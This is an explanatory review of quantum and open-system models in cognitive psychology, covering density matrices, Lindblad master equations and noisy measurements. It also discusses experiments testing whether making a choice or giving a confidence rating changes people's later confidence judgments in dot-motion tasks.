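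Physicists have trained classical networks to perform quantum operations for reasons unrelated to psychology. In *Emulating quantum computation with artificial neural networks* (2018), a small network learned a few basic operations on a pair of qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. It could then chain them to produce any quantum operation on two qubits. *The probabilistic world II* (2024) notes that the network correctly transforms the numbers that describe the quantum state but does not yet link them to the average values of classical two-valued units. A neural account of belief would similarly have to identify the brain activity that corresponds to the amplitudes.

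## The case for open-system models: both processes at once

A closed quantum model leaves out differences between people and changes in a person's attention from trial to trial. A Markov model allows for this variation, but it can't represent a person whose own answer is still unsettled. Kvam and colleagues argue that a full account needs both kinds of uncertainty. A person may be in a superposition of several levels of support, and the researcher may not know which superposition it is.

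Yearsley (2017), in *Advanced tools and concepts for quantum cognition*, argues against a purely classical description with the example of a box of biscuits. Yearsley has no preference between milk and dark chocolate and is equally likely to take either. Describing this with ordinary probabilities, as we would a tossed coin that nobody has looked at, implies that Yearsley has a true preference we don't know about, even though Yearsley isn't aware of one. The example isn't decisive, because a Markov model can put the person at the exact midpoint of the scale and let later noise determine the choice.

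The argument against a purely quantum model is stronger. Yearsley points out that the wave in a closed system never settles, so no amount of evidence could bring a person to a fixed belief. Martínez-Martínez and Sánchez-Burillo (2016), in *Quantum stochastic walks on networks for decision-making*, add that such a model's predictions depend on when the modeller chooses to stop the process.

Physicists use open-system models for objects that interact with surroundings too complicated to track. In psychology, the surroundings might be other thoughts, distractions or other people. The analogy is loose, and Yearsley admits that in practice modellers "pluck noisy evolutions out of thin air to do a particular job". The case for these models therefore depends much more on how well they describe behaviour than on where the equations came from.

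### The density matrix

Suppose a researcher tests equal numbers of left-handed and right-handed people without knowing who is which. A superposition with equal amplitudes for "left" and "right" would give the correct percentages, but it would describe each person as neither left-handed nor right-handed until asked. Yearsley uses this example to introduce the density matrix, a table that distinguishes a superposition from the researcher's uncertainty about which hand each person favors.

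For a person with amplitudes ψ, the entry in row i and column j is ψᵢ multiplied by the complex conjugate of ψⱼ (the same number with the sign of its imaginary part reversed). The diagonal entries are then the squared lengths of the amplitudes, which are the probabilities of the levels. For a group of people in different states, we average their matrices:

ρ = Σⱼ pⱼ ψⱼψⱼ†

Here pⱼ is the share of people in state ψⱼ, and the dagger turns the column of amplitudes into a row of their conjugates. The shares represent the researcher's uncertainty, and the amplitudes represent the person's. In the handedness example, the matrix for the superposition has 0.5 in all four entries, while the matrix for the real group has 0.5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

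In the two-level example of the quantum walk, the person has amplitudes of 0.866 and −0.5i after one interval. The density matrix is:

| | level 1 | level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| level 1 | 0.75 | 0.433i |
| level 2 | −0.433i | 0.25 |

If an experimenter asks the person for their level at this point and we average over the two answers, the off-diagonal entries become zero, which lowers the chance of ending at level 2 from 0.75 to 0.375.

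Now suppose that nobody asks, but noise multiplies the off-diagonal entries by a number k between 0 and 1. The diagonal entries contribute 0.1875 + 0.1875 to the chance of ending at level 2, as in the Markov model. The off-diagonal entries supply the cross term, which was 0.375 and is now 0.375k. The total is

0.375 + 0.375k = 0.375(1 + k)

This is the quantum value when k is 1 and the Markov value when k is 0. If the noise halves the off-diagonal entries, the chance is 0.56. This shrinking is called decoherence, and the smaller the entries are, the less difference asking the question makes.

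The density matrix does not always distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose half of a group has equal amplitudes for levels 1 and 2, and the other half has amplitudes of equal size but opposite sign. Everyone is in a superposition, but when we average the matrices, the off-diagonal entries cancel. The result is the same as for a group in which half the people are definitely at level 1 and half at level 2, so no experiment on unsorted members could tell the two groups apart. Yearsley also warns that every density matrix is diagonal if we describe it in terms of the right question, so whether a state looks classical depends on what the experimenter asks.

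### The master equation

The open-system model needs a rule for how the density matrix changes. Its master equation is

dρ/dt = −i(1 − w)(Hρ − ρH) + w Σ γᵢⱼ [LᵢⱼρLᵢⱼ† − ½(Lᵢⱼ†Lᵢⱼρ + ρLᵢⱼ†Lᵢⱼ)]

where the sum runs over moves to level i from level j. The mixing weight w sets how much each part contributes. Kvam and colleagues call it alpha, and Epping, Kvam and colleagues (2022), in *Open System Model of Choice and Response Time*, call it omega.

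The first part contains the Hamiltonian H of the quantum walk. The difference Hρ − ρH is called a commutator. When w is 0, only this part remains, and it is the Schrödinger equation rewritten for a density matrix. In the two-level example, it changes the probability of level 2 at a rate of

−iσ(ρ₁₂ − ρ₂₁)

With the entries in the table above, this rate is 0.866σ, so the probability is rising. The rate would be zero if the off-diagonal entries were zero, because H moves probability between levels only through them. This is why decoherence weakens the quantum part.

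The second part contains the Lindblad terms. Each matrix Lᵢⱼ has a one in row i and column j and zeros elsewhere, and represents a jump from level j to level i. The rate of that jump, γᵢⱼ, comes from the Markov model's intensity matrix K. With two levels, the rate is β for a jump up and α for a jump down.

The term LᵢⱼρLᵢⱼ† adds the probability that arrives at level i. The terms with the factor ½ remove the same amount from level j, and also shrink the off-diagonal entries in row j and column j. With two levels and w equal to 1, this gives:

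- dρ₂₂/dt = βρ₁₁ − αρ₂₂
- dρ₁₂/dt = −½(α + β)ρ₁₂

The first line is the Kolmogorov equation from the Markov model. It does not contain the off-diagonal entries, so they do not affect which level the person reports. The second line shows that these entries decay.

When w is between 0 and 1, the quantum and Markov parts both act on the same state. Busemeyer and colleagues simulated this with 101 levels and equal weights. Average support swung between 50 and 75 throughout the simulation in the purely quantum model, and climbed steadily to 86 in the purely Markov model. In one version of the open-system model, it swung at first and then settled at 86. That version could therefore describe people who waver early on and still reach a stable view.

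A simpler way to combine the two models would be to average their predictions. Busemeyer and colleagues reject this because the quantum part of the average would oscillate forever. Averaging would also suggest that a person switches from time to time between having a definite belief and having none. The open-system model uses a single state throughout, and Busemeyer writes in his lecture slides that "it isn't necessary to choose one versus the other".

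### Keeping the probabilities valid

The model makes sense only if ρ remains a density matrix. Its diagonal entries must add up to one, each off-diagonal entry must be the complex conjugate of its mirror image across the diagonal, and no answer to any question the model could represent may have a negative probability. The master equation guarantees all three conditions if none of the rates γᵢⱼ is negative.

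This caused difficulties when Busemeyer and colleagues connected the equation to standard Markov models. They first considered using every entry of K as a rate. When w is 1, the level probabilities then follow the Markov model exactly. But the diagonal entries of K are negative, and these negative rates exactly cancel the shrinking of the density matrix's off-diagonal entries, so the Lindblad terms no longer cause decoherence. The negative rates also remove the guarantee that the probabilities stay valid.

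Busemeyer and colleagues report that this had not been a major problem in the examples they examined, but it is easy to construct an example where it is. If upward jumps are four times as frequent as downward ones in their two-level example with equal weights, the state settles at probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, as in the Markov model, with off-diagonal entries of 0.6. A valid density matrix with those probabilities can't have off-diagonal entries larger than 0.4 (the square root of 0.2 × 0.8), so the model predicts a state that no group of people could be in.

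Their alternative was to use the entries of the transition matrix T(τ) for a fixed time τ. These are never negative, so the state stays valid and the off-diagonal entries shrink. But this version adds a parameter, τ, and its Markov part has a different time scale from the original model. It also changes the long-run predictions. In the example with four upward jumps for every downward one, the chance of level 2 settles at 0.6 instead of 0.8 if τ is long. Busemeyer and colleagues thought it was too early to choose between the versions and recommended trying both.

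The conditions in Asano, Basieva and Khrennikov (2026), in *Quantum-Like Models of Cognition and Decision Making*, suggest a simpler solution. They give each jump between two different levels its own non-negative rate. For a Markov model, this means using only the off-diagonal entries of K, as in the two-level equations above. The state then stays valid, the level probabilities match those of the Markov model when w is 1, and no further parameter is needed.

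Asano and colleagues also prove that decoherence cannot remove every off-diagonal entry if H connects two levels with different long-run probabilities. In a quantum walk, H connects every pair of neighbouring levels, and any drift makes their probabilities unequal. The off-diagonal entries in Kvam and colleagues' model therefore cannot all settle at exactly zero while H is still acting, although they describe the model as starting out quantum and ending with zeros there. A question could therefore still alter later answers, if only slightly, after the person's average belief had stopped moving.

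### Noisy answers

People also make mistakes when they respond. They click the wrong box when hurried, or lose concentration in a long experiment. Yearsley shows how to include these mistakes in a quantum model by replacing the matrices that represent the answers.

For a perfect measurement with two levels, M₁ keeps the probability of level 1 and M₂ keeps that of level 2. If people give the wrong answer with a small probability ε, the matrices become

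E₁ = (1 − ε)M₁ + εM₂ and E₂ = εM₁ + (1 − ε)M₂

These add up to the identity matrix, so the probabilities of the two answers add up to one. Physicists call such a set a positive operator-valued measure, or POVM. In the two-level example, if ε is 5%, the chance of reporting level 1 after one interval falls from 0.75 to 0.725. Someone who has just reported level 1 would always repeat the answer under a perfect measurement if asked again at once, but here they repeat it about 93% of the time.

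To predict later answers, the modeller also has to decide how a noisy answer changes the person's state. Yearsley mostly uses the simplest rule, which applies the square root of E₁ or E₂ to the state, so the state only partly collapses. Averaged over the two answers, the question multiplies the off-diagonal entries by 2√(ε(1 − ε)), which plays the same role as k and is 0.44 when ε is 5%. The chance of ending at level 2 is then 0.54 if the experimenter asks at the midpoint, compared with 0.75 if nobody asks.

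The person may instead settle fully on one level and then press the wrong button. The off-diagonal entries then disappear and the chance of ending at level 2 is 0.375, just as with a perfect measurement. The interference effect is also 0.375, compared with 0.21 in the other account, even though both have the same error rate. An experimenter who finds a smaller effect than expected therefore can't attribute it to careless responding without specifying the kind of carelessness.

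Yearsley calculates how noise of the first kind changes order effects, in which people answer a pair of questions differently depending on which comes first. In an idealized example, the chance of a particular pair of answers is 0.25 in one order and zero in the other. With 1% noise, the difference falls to about 0.20, and with 5%, to about 0.13. Yearsley considers these error rates realistic, so ordinary mistakes should weaken quantum effects without hiding them.

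### Is the combined model just more flexible?

An open-system model has more parameters than either pure model. The version that Kvam and colleagues fitted to preferences has six main parameters, compared with three for each of its rivals. The extra parameters might let it fit better even if nothing about the mind is quantum.

One example of the problem is Martínez-Martínez and Sánchez-Burillo's model of an experiment with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. When players knew that their opponent would defect, 91% of them defected, and when they knew that the opponent would cooperate, 84% did, but only 66% did when they didn't know. The model matched all three figures after the researchers adjusted three parameters. Because it had as many parameters as there were results, the match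 did not test the model's predictions. The fit does show that the purely classical version of the model could not produce the drop to 66% at any setting.

Supporters of open-system models reply that the pure quantum and pure Markov models are special cases of the combined one. Busemeyer and colleagues point out that the fitted weight should move to 1 if the quantum part is not needed and to 0 if the Markov part is not needed. A researcher therefore doesn't have to assume in advance that both processes are at work.

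The fitted weight will rarely be exactly 0 or 1, because of chance variation in the data. The combined model also fits at least as well as either pure model, as long as the search finds its best settings, because both are special cases of it. Epping and colleagues therefore tested whether G² fell by more than chance would explain. Their combined model has two more parameters than either pure model, so the usual standard requires G² to fall by about 6 points. This threshold is only approximate here, because a weight of exactly 1 is at the edge of its range and leaves the quantum drift with no effect on the predictions.

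The weight can also be hard to interpret. In the equation that Kvam and colleagues published, the quantum and Markov parts each have their own drift and diffusion, and the weight only scales them up or down. If we change the weight from 0.5 to 0.25, we can get exactly the same predictions by doubling the Markov parameters and reducing the quantum ones by a third. So the data can show that both parts are needed, but not that a person is, say, a quarter classical. Epping and colleagues removed this ambiguity by giving both parts the same diffusion parameter, on the grounds that probability and amplitude should spread at the same rate. This gives the weight a definite value, but its meaning depends on that assumption.

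Even a weight clearly below 1 shows only that adding this quantum walk to this Markov model improved the fit, not that beliefs are partly indefinite. If the Markov part lacks an important process, such as drift variability or shifts of attention, the quantum part may fit the pattern left by that missing process. Kvam and colleagues used adjusted R², a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters, as BIC does, but would not reveal this kind of mistake.

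Predicting new data is a better check, because a part that only compensates for a missing process need not work in a new condition. In their review, Busemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons of fit may not settle which model best explains response times, and that generalization tests may be necessary. The open-system model suits such a test because the same parameters determine how quickly swings in belief die down and how much an earlier question changes later answers. A researcher could estimate these parameters from people who gave only one rating, at various times, and then predict the ratings of people who had first made a choice.

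## Does making a choice change later confidence?

Suppose two people watch the same moving dots for two seconds and then rate their confidence, but one of them also has to choose a direction after half a second. An ordinary Markov model predicts that the choice does not change the overall distribution of ratings, while a quantum model usually predicts that it does. *Interference effects of choice on confidence* (Kvam, Pleskac and colleagues, 2015) tested these predictions.

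### Choosing compared with clicking

Nine people each completed 2,688 trials over five sessions, at the same four levels of dot coherence as in the two-rating experiment. Half a second after the dots appeared, participants received a prompt to respond. In half of the blocks, they clicked a mouse button to choose left or right. In the other half, they clicked a button specified beforehand, which required no decision. The dots stayed on the screen until a second prompt, when participants rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that the drift was to the right. In both conditions, participants therefore saw the same kind of display for the same time and clicked a button before giving their rating.

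The second prompt came 0.05, 0.75 or 1.5 seconds after the first response. Busemeyer and Wang (2019), in *Hilbert space multidimensional modelling of continuous measurements*, give the shortest delay as 0.5 seconds, but this is probably a misplaced decimal point. Busemeyer and colleagues give 0.05, as does Kouassi (2023) in *Evidence Accumulation Model Insights Into Cognitive Processes*, a doctoral thesis that includes three follow-up experiments. The difference matters because 0.05 seconds leaves almost no time for further processing, and the quantum model predicts almost no interference at that delay, which makes it a useful control.

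After making a choice, participants gave ratings that were less extreme (closer to 50) and more accurate. The text of Packham's (2015) news report, *New model describes cognitive decision making as the collapse of a quantum superstate*, gives the opposite direction, but the abstract it reproduces is clear. According to Kouassi, the effect was strongest at the two longer delays. One would expect this if the effect builds up as people process more evidence.

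Choosing may have made people's confidence ratings more accurate simply by making them less overconfident, without helping them see the dots better. Kouassi describes overconfidence as the biggest difference between the two conditions in the original experiment. To see how reducing it can improve accuracy, suppose someone is right 75% of the time but always rates the chance of being right at 90%. A common way to score such ratings is to square the difference between the rating and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and an error as 0. The average penalty is 0.21. If the person says 80% instead, it falls to 0.19, although they know no more than before.

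### The three people who showed no effect

Each participant completed many trials, so Kvam and colleagues could also analyze each person's data separately. Six of the nine showed a credible interference effect ("credible" is roughly the Bayesian counterpart of "statistically significant").

Busemeyer and colleagues argue that the other three participants are still consistent with the quantum model, because the model can produce interference only if people take in further evidence after the choice, and these three showed no credible sign of doing so. This is a fair reading of the model, but their results don't favour it over the alternatives. An ordinary Markov model also predicts no effect for them, as does any model in which a choice affects only how people use later evidence. A lack of credible evidence for further processing is also weaker than evidence that none took place.

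The quantum model predicts, without any fitting, that making a choice changes later confidence, but whether ratings become more or less extreme depends on its parameters and the timing. In a small version with four levels, two for "left" and two for "right", suppose there is no drift, the person starts with equal amplitudes on the two middle levels, and σ multiplied by the length of each interval is 40 degrees. If they aren't asked anything after the first interval, they have a 0.80 chance of ending at one of the two outermost levels. If they have to choose left or right at that point, the chance is 0.88, so the choice makes their later ratings more extreme. *On the use of discrete-time quantum walks in decision theory* describes a prior choice in the dot task as either raising or lowering confidence, depending on the delay.

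### The Bayesian model comparison

Kvam and colleagues also used Bayes factors to test which model best explained the full set of choices and ratings. The quantum walk and the basic Markov model had the same number of parameters. Because the basic Markov model cannot produce interference at any parameter setting, the researchers also tested Markov models modified to produce it.

Busemeyer and colleagues report that the quantum model did better than every Markov model, including the altered ones, "across all nine participants". Elsewhere, the same group reports that the data favoured the quantum model for seven participants. "Across all nine" could mean each person separately or the nine taken together. The second reading is compatible with the figure of seven, because the combined evidence can favour a model even when two people's data favour its rival. Whether the correct number is seven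 or nine, the quantum model did better for more people than the six who showed a credible interference effect, so interference was probably not its only advantage.

Busemeyer and colleagues mention another likely advantage of the quantum model. Ratings often clustered at several separate places on the scale. A quantum wave can have several peaks, while the basic Markov model gives a smooth distribution with only one. Matching these clusters may explain much of the quantum model's better fit, because the comparison covered ratings as well as choices. But people may also cluster their ratings because they like certain numbers, such as 50 or 75. A Markov model that rounds support to a favourite number could produce the same clusters and would still represent belief as definite.

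The comparison also did not test whether the models could predict a new condition. Busemeyer and colleagues later tested this with two ratings in a row.

### Classical ways for a choice to matter

The interference effect is strong evidence against Markov models in which answering changes nothing. But as Busemeyer and colleagues note, the Markov prediction assumes that only the dots determine how support moves after the first response. Choosing could also change how people treat later evidence.

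Bronfman and colleagues (2015), in *Decisions reduce sensitivity to subsequent information*, found that making a choice affected people's later judgments. In one of their tasks, people saw eight numbers and either judged whether the average was above or below 50 or just pressed the space bar. They then saw eight more numbers and estimated the average of all sixteen. People who had made the judgment gave less weight to the later numbers, and their estimates were less accurate. In a second experiment, with simple visual evidence, choosing made people less likely to revise their decisions.

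The researchers compared two explanations, that choosing shifts a person's support towards the chosen side by a fixed amount, or that it reduces the gain, the weight given to each new piece of evidence. Their modelling favoured the second. Suppose a person's support for the correct direction of the dots averages 58 at the first prompt and would reach 70 by the second. If choosing reduces the weight of later evidence by a quarter, support will reach only 67. The rating is then less extreme, as Kvam and colleagues observed, and the difference grows with the delay because there is more later evidence to discount.

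Bronfman and colleagues found that choosing made estimates worse, while Kvam and colleagues found that it made ratings more accurate. Both results can follow from reduced gain. People estimate an average less accurately when they neglect half of the numbers, but an overconfident person's confidence rating can become more accurate when it moves closer to 50.

Other research points to a more selective change. In *Confirmation bias through selective overweighting of choice-consistent evidence* (Talluri, Urai and colleagues, 2018), ten people saw two clouds of moving dots, one after the other. After the first, they judged whether the dots were moving clockwise or anticlockwise of a reference line. After the second, they estimated the average direction of the two clouds. The second cloud's direction was set independently of the first's, so it could agree or disagree with the participant's choice.

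Participants gave more weight to the second cloud when it agreed with their choice. A shift towards the chosen side could explain the overall estimates, but not why people became more sensitive to small differences in direction when the new evidence agreed with them. For nine of the ten participants, slow changes in noise that affected both answers explained the results less well than a change in weighting did. Participants' choices predicted the weights better than the first cloud's actual direction did, which suggests that choosing caused the change. Talluri and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed the number task.

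On its own, this bias would make confidence ratings more extreme overall, the opposite of the observed effect. In the dot-motion experiment, the drift keeps the same direction, so later evidence tends to agree with a correct choice. If choosing increased the weight of that evidence by a quarter, the average support in the example would reach 73 instead of 70. After an error, the bias would slow the correction. Someone who chose left with their support at 46 would reach only 55 instead of 58 if contrary evidence lost a quarter of its weight. But most choices are correct, so the first effect would outweigh the second.

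The different accounts therefore make these predictions for confidence after a choice, compared with confidence after a click:

| Effect of choosing | Later confidence |
|---|---|
| No effect on how support moves (ordinary Markov model) | Unchanged |
| Support shifts towards the chosen side | More extreme |
| Agreeing evidence counts more and contrary evidence less | More extreme on balance |
| All later evidence counts less | Less extreme |
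| A quantum state collapses | More or less extreme, depending on parameters and timing |

### Which change is larger?

People might both discount later evidence in general and favour the part that agrees with their choice. Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2021), in *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence*, looked for both effects in the same data. They reanalysed the dot and number tasks, this time including the trials in which people had pressed a button halfway through without making a choice. Their study compares a choice with a plain response, so it is a close classical parallel to the experiment by Kvam and colleagues.

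People were less sensitive overall to later evidence after making a choice, but not after simply pressing a button. The choice also reversed the balance between early and late evidence in their final estimates. If the same happens with confidence ratings, the ratings should become less extreme after a choice, even though people favour evidence that agrees with their choice. This is an inference from a different task, in which participants estimated averages and did not rate their confidence.

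The researchers also found that people's pupils widened more during a choice than during a plain button press, a sign of greater arousal. The button press therefore controls well for the movement involved in choosing, but not for the mental effort. In a classical model, that effort could affect how people process the dots that follow.

The 2021 study also improves on the original experiment by telling participants whether they had to choose only after they had seen the first half of the evidence. In the original, by Kvam and colleagues, each block contained only one kind of trial, and a mark on the screen identified it before the dots appeared, so participants could prepare differently from the start. Reduced attention early on when no choice was coming, the simplest such difference, doesn't explain the result, because it should have made ratings on those trials less extreme, and they were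 more extreme. Other differences in preparation remain possible.

### What supporters of the quantum model reply

Busemeyer and colleagues object that changes made to a Markov model to explain interference are post hoc and add complexity. The quantum model predicts interference from its basic assumptions, and it existed in 2006, nine years before the experiment. In a talk abstract published by the Australian Mathematical Sciences Institute, a researcher similarly writes that classical models, including one in which people keep processing evidence after they choose, cannot "parsimoniously account" for the effect. That wording does not rule out a more complicated classical explanation.

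The objection works against a change invented to rescue the Markov model, but it is weaker against reduced gain, which Bronfman and colleagues proposed to explain different data. They released those data in June 2015, two months before the paper by Kvam and colleagues appeared. The Markov model still needs an added parameter for the size of the reduction, while the quantum walk needs nothing extra. But a modeller could estimate that parameter from a task like the number task and then test it on confidence ratings.

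Supporters can also point out that the altered Markov models lost the Bayesian comparison. That result is evidence against the particular alterations Kvam and colleagues tried. It is weaker evidence against a model that combines a general loss of sensitivity with a preference for agreeing evidence, since Talluri and colleagues published their evidence for that preference three years later. A fair comparison would also give the classical model a way to produce clusters of ratings, so that the result depended on the interference effect.

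A more direct test would be to remove the dots after the first response. A person can't give less weight to new evidence if there isn't any, so the effect should disappear in the simplest version of the reduced-gain model. In the quantum model, amplitude can keep spreading between levels while the person thinks, so interference could remain. *Post choice information integration* (2014) has already varied what people can see after choosing, to find out whether confidence draws on new evidence. The test would be imperfect because people can keep processing dots they remember.

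Trial difficulty could also help separate the explanations. *Evidence or Confidence* cites research in which people who felt confident in a choice then processed only evidence that agreed with it. If this also happens in the dot task, the preference for agreeing evidence should be strongest on easy trials. Quantum interference should instead be strongest on hard trials.

### Attempts to repeat the result

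Kouassi made the closest attempt at a replication, running three versions of the task with a few hundred trials per person. In the first, 26 people gave a second left-or-right answer, in their own time, instead of a confidence rating. In the second, ten people gave this answer when prompted, one second after their first response. In the third, which was the most similar to the original, 16 people finished by saying whether they were slightly, moderately or very confident that the dots were moving left or right.

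Choosing did not significantly change the accuracy of the final answer in any of the three experiments. People answered faster after a choice than after a plain key press, by 0.13 seconds in the first experiment and 0.07 seconds in the other two. But the reported statistics were calculated as if each trial came from a different person, which overstates how certain these differences are.

In the third experiment, people said "very confident" and "slightly confident" more often after a choice, and "moderately confident" less often. Kouassi describes this as a shift towards more extreme ratings and considers it inconsistent with the original result. But "slightly confident" is close to the middle of Kvam and colleagues' scale, so a move towards it makes a rating less extreme in their sense. "Slightly confident" ratings also increased more than "very confident" ratings. If the three grades are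 equally spaced, average confidence fell slightly after a choice, as in the original experiment. Kouassi reports no statistical test of this pattern, so it neither confirms nor clearly contradicts the original effect.

Kouassi suggests that response priming could explain both the new results and the original ones. Participants who had just chosen a direction already had their fingers in place for a similar response, while those who had pressed the space bar had to move their hands. This plausibly explains the faster answers in the new experiments. It explains the original result less well, because participants there clicked a mouse in both conditions, and having a hand in position would not obviously make a rating less extreme. Kouassi also argues that an ordinary evidence accumulation model could account for the interference effect, but leaves fitting one to these data for future work.

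## Two confidence ratings in a row: predicting an untried condition

A confidence rating commits a person to less than a choice does, because anyone who is unsure can answer 50. In a 2019 experiment, Busemeyer and colleagues examined whether giving a rating still changes what people say later, and they ran a generalization test on the Markov and quantum models.

### The three conditions

Eleven people, mostly students at Michigan State University, each completed about 1,000 trials over three sessions. On every trial they rated their confidence twice, at one of three pairs of times:

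| Condition | First rating | Second rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| 2 | 1.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| 3 | 0.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

According to the review by Busemeyer and colleagues, the researchers originally designed this experiment to test the temporal Bell inequality, but that test was inconclusive. The computer randomly mixed the conditions and the four levels of dot coherence within each block of 12 trials, so participants could not prepare for a condition in advance, unlike in the experiment on choice and confidence. While a participant moved the joystick, the dots stopped drifting together and only flickered at random. The times in the table therefore include only useful motion, not the time spent answering.

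For the analysis, the researchers reversed the scale on trials with leftward motion, so that 100 always meant certainty about the correct direction and 0 meant certainty about the wrong one. Ratings clustered near the ends and the middle of the scale, so the researchers grouped them into low (0 to 33), medium (34 to 66) and high (67 to 100).

### Does a rating change the next one?

The interference test compares the ratings people gave after 1.5 seconds of motion in conditions 1 and 2. In condition 1 this was their second rating, and in condition 2 it was their first. As in the experiment on choice, only the quantum model predicts a difference.

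Busemeyer and colleagues measured the difference for each person with G², which here compares two sets of data instead of a model with data. They then added up the 11 values at each level of dot coherence. If the earlier rating had no effect, the total should be about 22 and would exceed 33.9 only 5% of the time. The totals were 38.0 at 2% coherence, 27.6 at 4%, 25.4 at 8% and 28.1 at 16%.

Only the 2% coherence level passes the test, although Busemeyer and colleagues write that the effect occurred at the low coherence levels, in the plural. Running four tests also makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. The usual correction for this raises the critical value to about 39.5, just above the 2% level's total of 38.0. But all four totals are above 22, and their sum is 119.1, against a critical value of about 111. So there is some evidence of an effect overall, but little evidence that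 it is limited to the hardest trials. Three of the 11 participants showed a significant effect at the 2% and 4% levels, compared with six of nine in the experiment on choice.

The first report of the same experiment, *Comparing Markov versus quantum dynamic models of changes in confidence* (Busemeyer, Kvam and Pleskac, 2018), was more positive. It divided the ratings into ten groups and found significant differences at every coherence level except 16%. Ten groups can reveal shifts that three would hide, but each person gave only about 80 ratings per condition at each level. Most of these fell into a few clusters, so some of the ten groups must have been nearly empty. The test is unreliable with such small counts, which the researchers gave as one reason for later using three groups.

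According to the 2018 report, at 2% coherence people gave fewer ratings at the low end and more at the higher levels after an earlier rating. The researchers say this agrees with their experiment on choice. The shift resembles the gain in accuracy they found there, but it isn't clearly the same as a move towards the middle of the scale.

The design also lacks the button click that served as a control in the earlier experiment. Nothing interrupted people after half a second in condition 2, so a difference between the conditions could come from the interruption itself. People who stop to move a joystick also have more time to forget or reconsider what they have seen, and a Markov model predicts identical ratings only if their support does not change during the pause.

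The quantum model requires that people keep processing evidence after the first rating. Between the two ratings, average confidence in the correct direction rose by 1.3 points at 2% coherence, 1.0 at 4%, 2.8 at 8% and 2.0 at 16%. These changes were jointly significant, but the change at 4% varied so much between people that it is not clearly different from zero on its own. At 8% and 16%, people clearly took in more evidence, yet the interference was not significant. The quantum model can also explain this, since it predicts weaker interference on easy trials. The missing effects are therefore not strong evidence against the model, but because it can accommodate so many outcomes, the one effect that did appear is also weaker evidence for it.

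### Why would a rating disturb belief less than a choice?

Busemeyer and colleagues suggest that making a choice may collapse the state more effectively than giving a confidence rating. Busemeyer and Wang similarly contrast a "resolute" decision with an "irresolute" confidence judgment. This difference is psychologically plausible but does not follow from the model. Collapse after a choice keeps half of the levels, a rating in one of three groups keeps a third, and a rating of exactly 70 keeps one, so a rating should usually disturb the state at least as much as a choice.

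An exception occurs when the wave is still close to 50, because a medium rating then leaves it almost intact, while a choice cuts it in two. But even at 2% coherence, only about a third of the first ratings after half a second were medium, so on most trials the rating should have removed much of the wave. The interference test only checks whether the two distributions differ. A better test would compare the size and direction of the observed effect with what the fitted quantum model predicts for each person.

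### Predicting the third condition

For the generalization test, Busemeyer and colleagues fitted each model to conditions 1 and 2, separately for each person and coherence level. They then used the same parameter values to predict how often each pair of ratings would occur in condition 3.

Condition 3 introduces a two-second gap between ratings. In a Markov model, this is the same as two one-second gaps in a row, but in the quantum model the wave evolves for two seconds without collapsing. The models therefore disagree about condition 3 for the same reason they disagree about interference.

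The test was only a fairly small step beyond the fitted data, though. Trials in conditions 1 and 3 are identical up to the first rating. When the researchers tested whether the pairs of ratings differed between conditions, they found a G² of 116.9 for conditions 1 and 3, just above the critical value of about 111. The difference between conditions 2 and 3 was much larger, at 192.4. Copying the results of condition 1 would therefore have predicted condition 3 fairly well.

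The table gives G² for the Markov model minus G² for the quantum model, summed over the 11 participants. Positive numbers favour the quantum model. The two right-hand columns use a Markov model with drift variability, and their fitted values leave out the penalty for its extra parameter.

| Dot coherence | Basic Markov, fitted conditions | Basic Markov, new condition | With drift variability, fitted conditions | With drift variability, new condition |
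|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 675 | 350 | 111 | 74 |
| 4% | 703 | 306 | −72 | 30 |
| 8% | 595 | 260 | −206 | −160 |
| 16% | 230 | 40 | −175 | −160 |

The quantum model predicted condition 3 better than the basic Markov model at every coherence level. It did better for eight of the 11 participants at 2, 4 and 8% coherence, but for only five at 16%. Flexibility alone does not explain its success at the lower levels. If the quantum model had only been matching chance features of the fitted data, its lead per trial should have shrunk in condition 3. The fitted conditions contain twice as many trials as condition 3, so the lead of 675 in the fitted conditions corresponds to about 338 in condition 3, where the actual lead was 350.

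The result at 16% is much less secure. In the 2018 report, the differences were 207, 156, 166 and −114, so the Markov model did better at 16%. That analysis divided the scale into 101 levels instead of 99, which seems too small a change to explain the reversal.

The researchers also fitted conditions 1 and 3 to predict condition 2, and conditions 2 and 3 to predict condition 1. They report that the results, given in a supplement, were consistent with the planned test. They mention this before introducing drift variability, so these results appear to concern only the basic Markov model.

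### Letting the drift vary

The basic Markov model assumes that the drift is the same on every trial for a given person and coherence level. Diffusion modellers had long since abandoned that assumption, and in this experiment the dots themselves violated it. In a draft from May 2019, Busemeyer and colleagues explain that the number of drifting dots varied at random from trial to trial, like the number of heads in 70 tosses of a biased coin. At 2% coherence, an average of 1.4 dots would have drifted per trial, and about a quarter of the trials would have had no drifting dots.

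In the published version, the researchers let the drift μ follow an approximately normal distribution. To predict a pair of ratings, they calculated the Markov model's prediction for each possible drift and took the weighted average:

p(first rating, second rating) = Σ p(μ) × p(first rating, second rating | μ)

This adds a third parameter, the spread of the drifts, but the model still predicts no interference.

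With this change, the quantum model's lead in the new condition shrank to 74 points at 2% coherence and 30 at 4%. At 8% and 16%, the Markov model led by 160. The lead at 4% is small for 11 people, and the quantum model gave the better prediction for only five of them at 4% and two at 8%.

### Where each model goes wrong

The next table shows the percentage of trials on which each pair of ratings occurred in condition 3 at 2% coherence, averaged over participants.

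| First and second rating | Observed | Basic Markov | Quantum | Markov with drift variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | 20 | 9 | 14 | 24 |
| Low, medium | 2 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Low, high | 7 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Medium, low | 4 | 11 | 5 | 8 |
| Medium, medium | 23 | 30 | 31 | 20 |
| Medium, high | 5 | 16 | 7 | 9 |
| High, low | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| High, medium | 2 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| High, high | 32 | 15 | 25 | 32 |

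Participants gave many ratings at both ends of the scale, and on 75% of trials their second rating fell in the same group as their first. The basic Markov model predicts only 54%. In that model, support starts near the middle and moves in small steps with a single drift, so the model cannot easily produce many ratings at both ends. The quantum model predicts 70%, because its wave can spread to both ends. Adding drift variability to the Markov model raises its prediction to 76%, because the drift then carries support strongly towards the correct side on some trials and strongly towards the wrong side on others.

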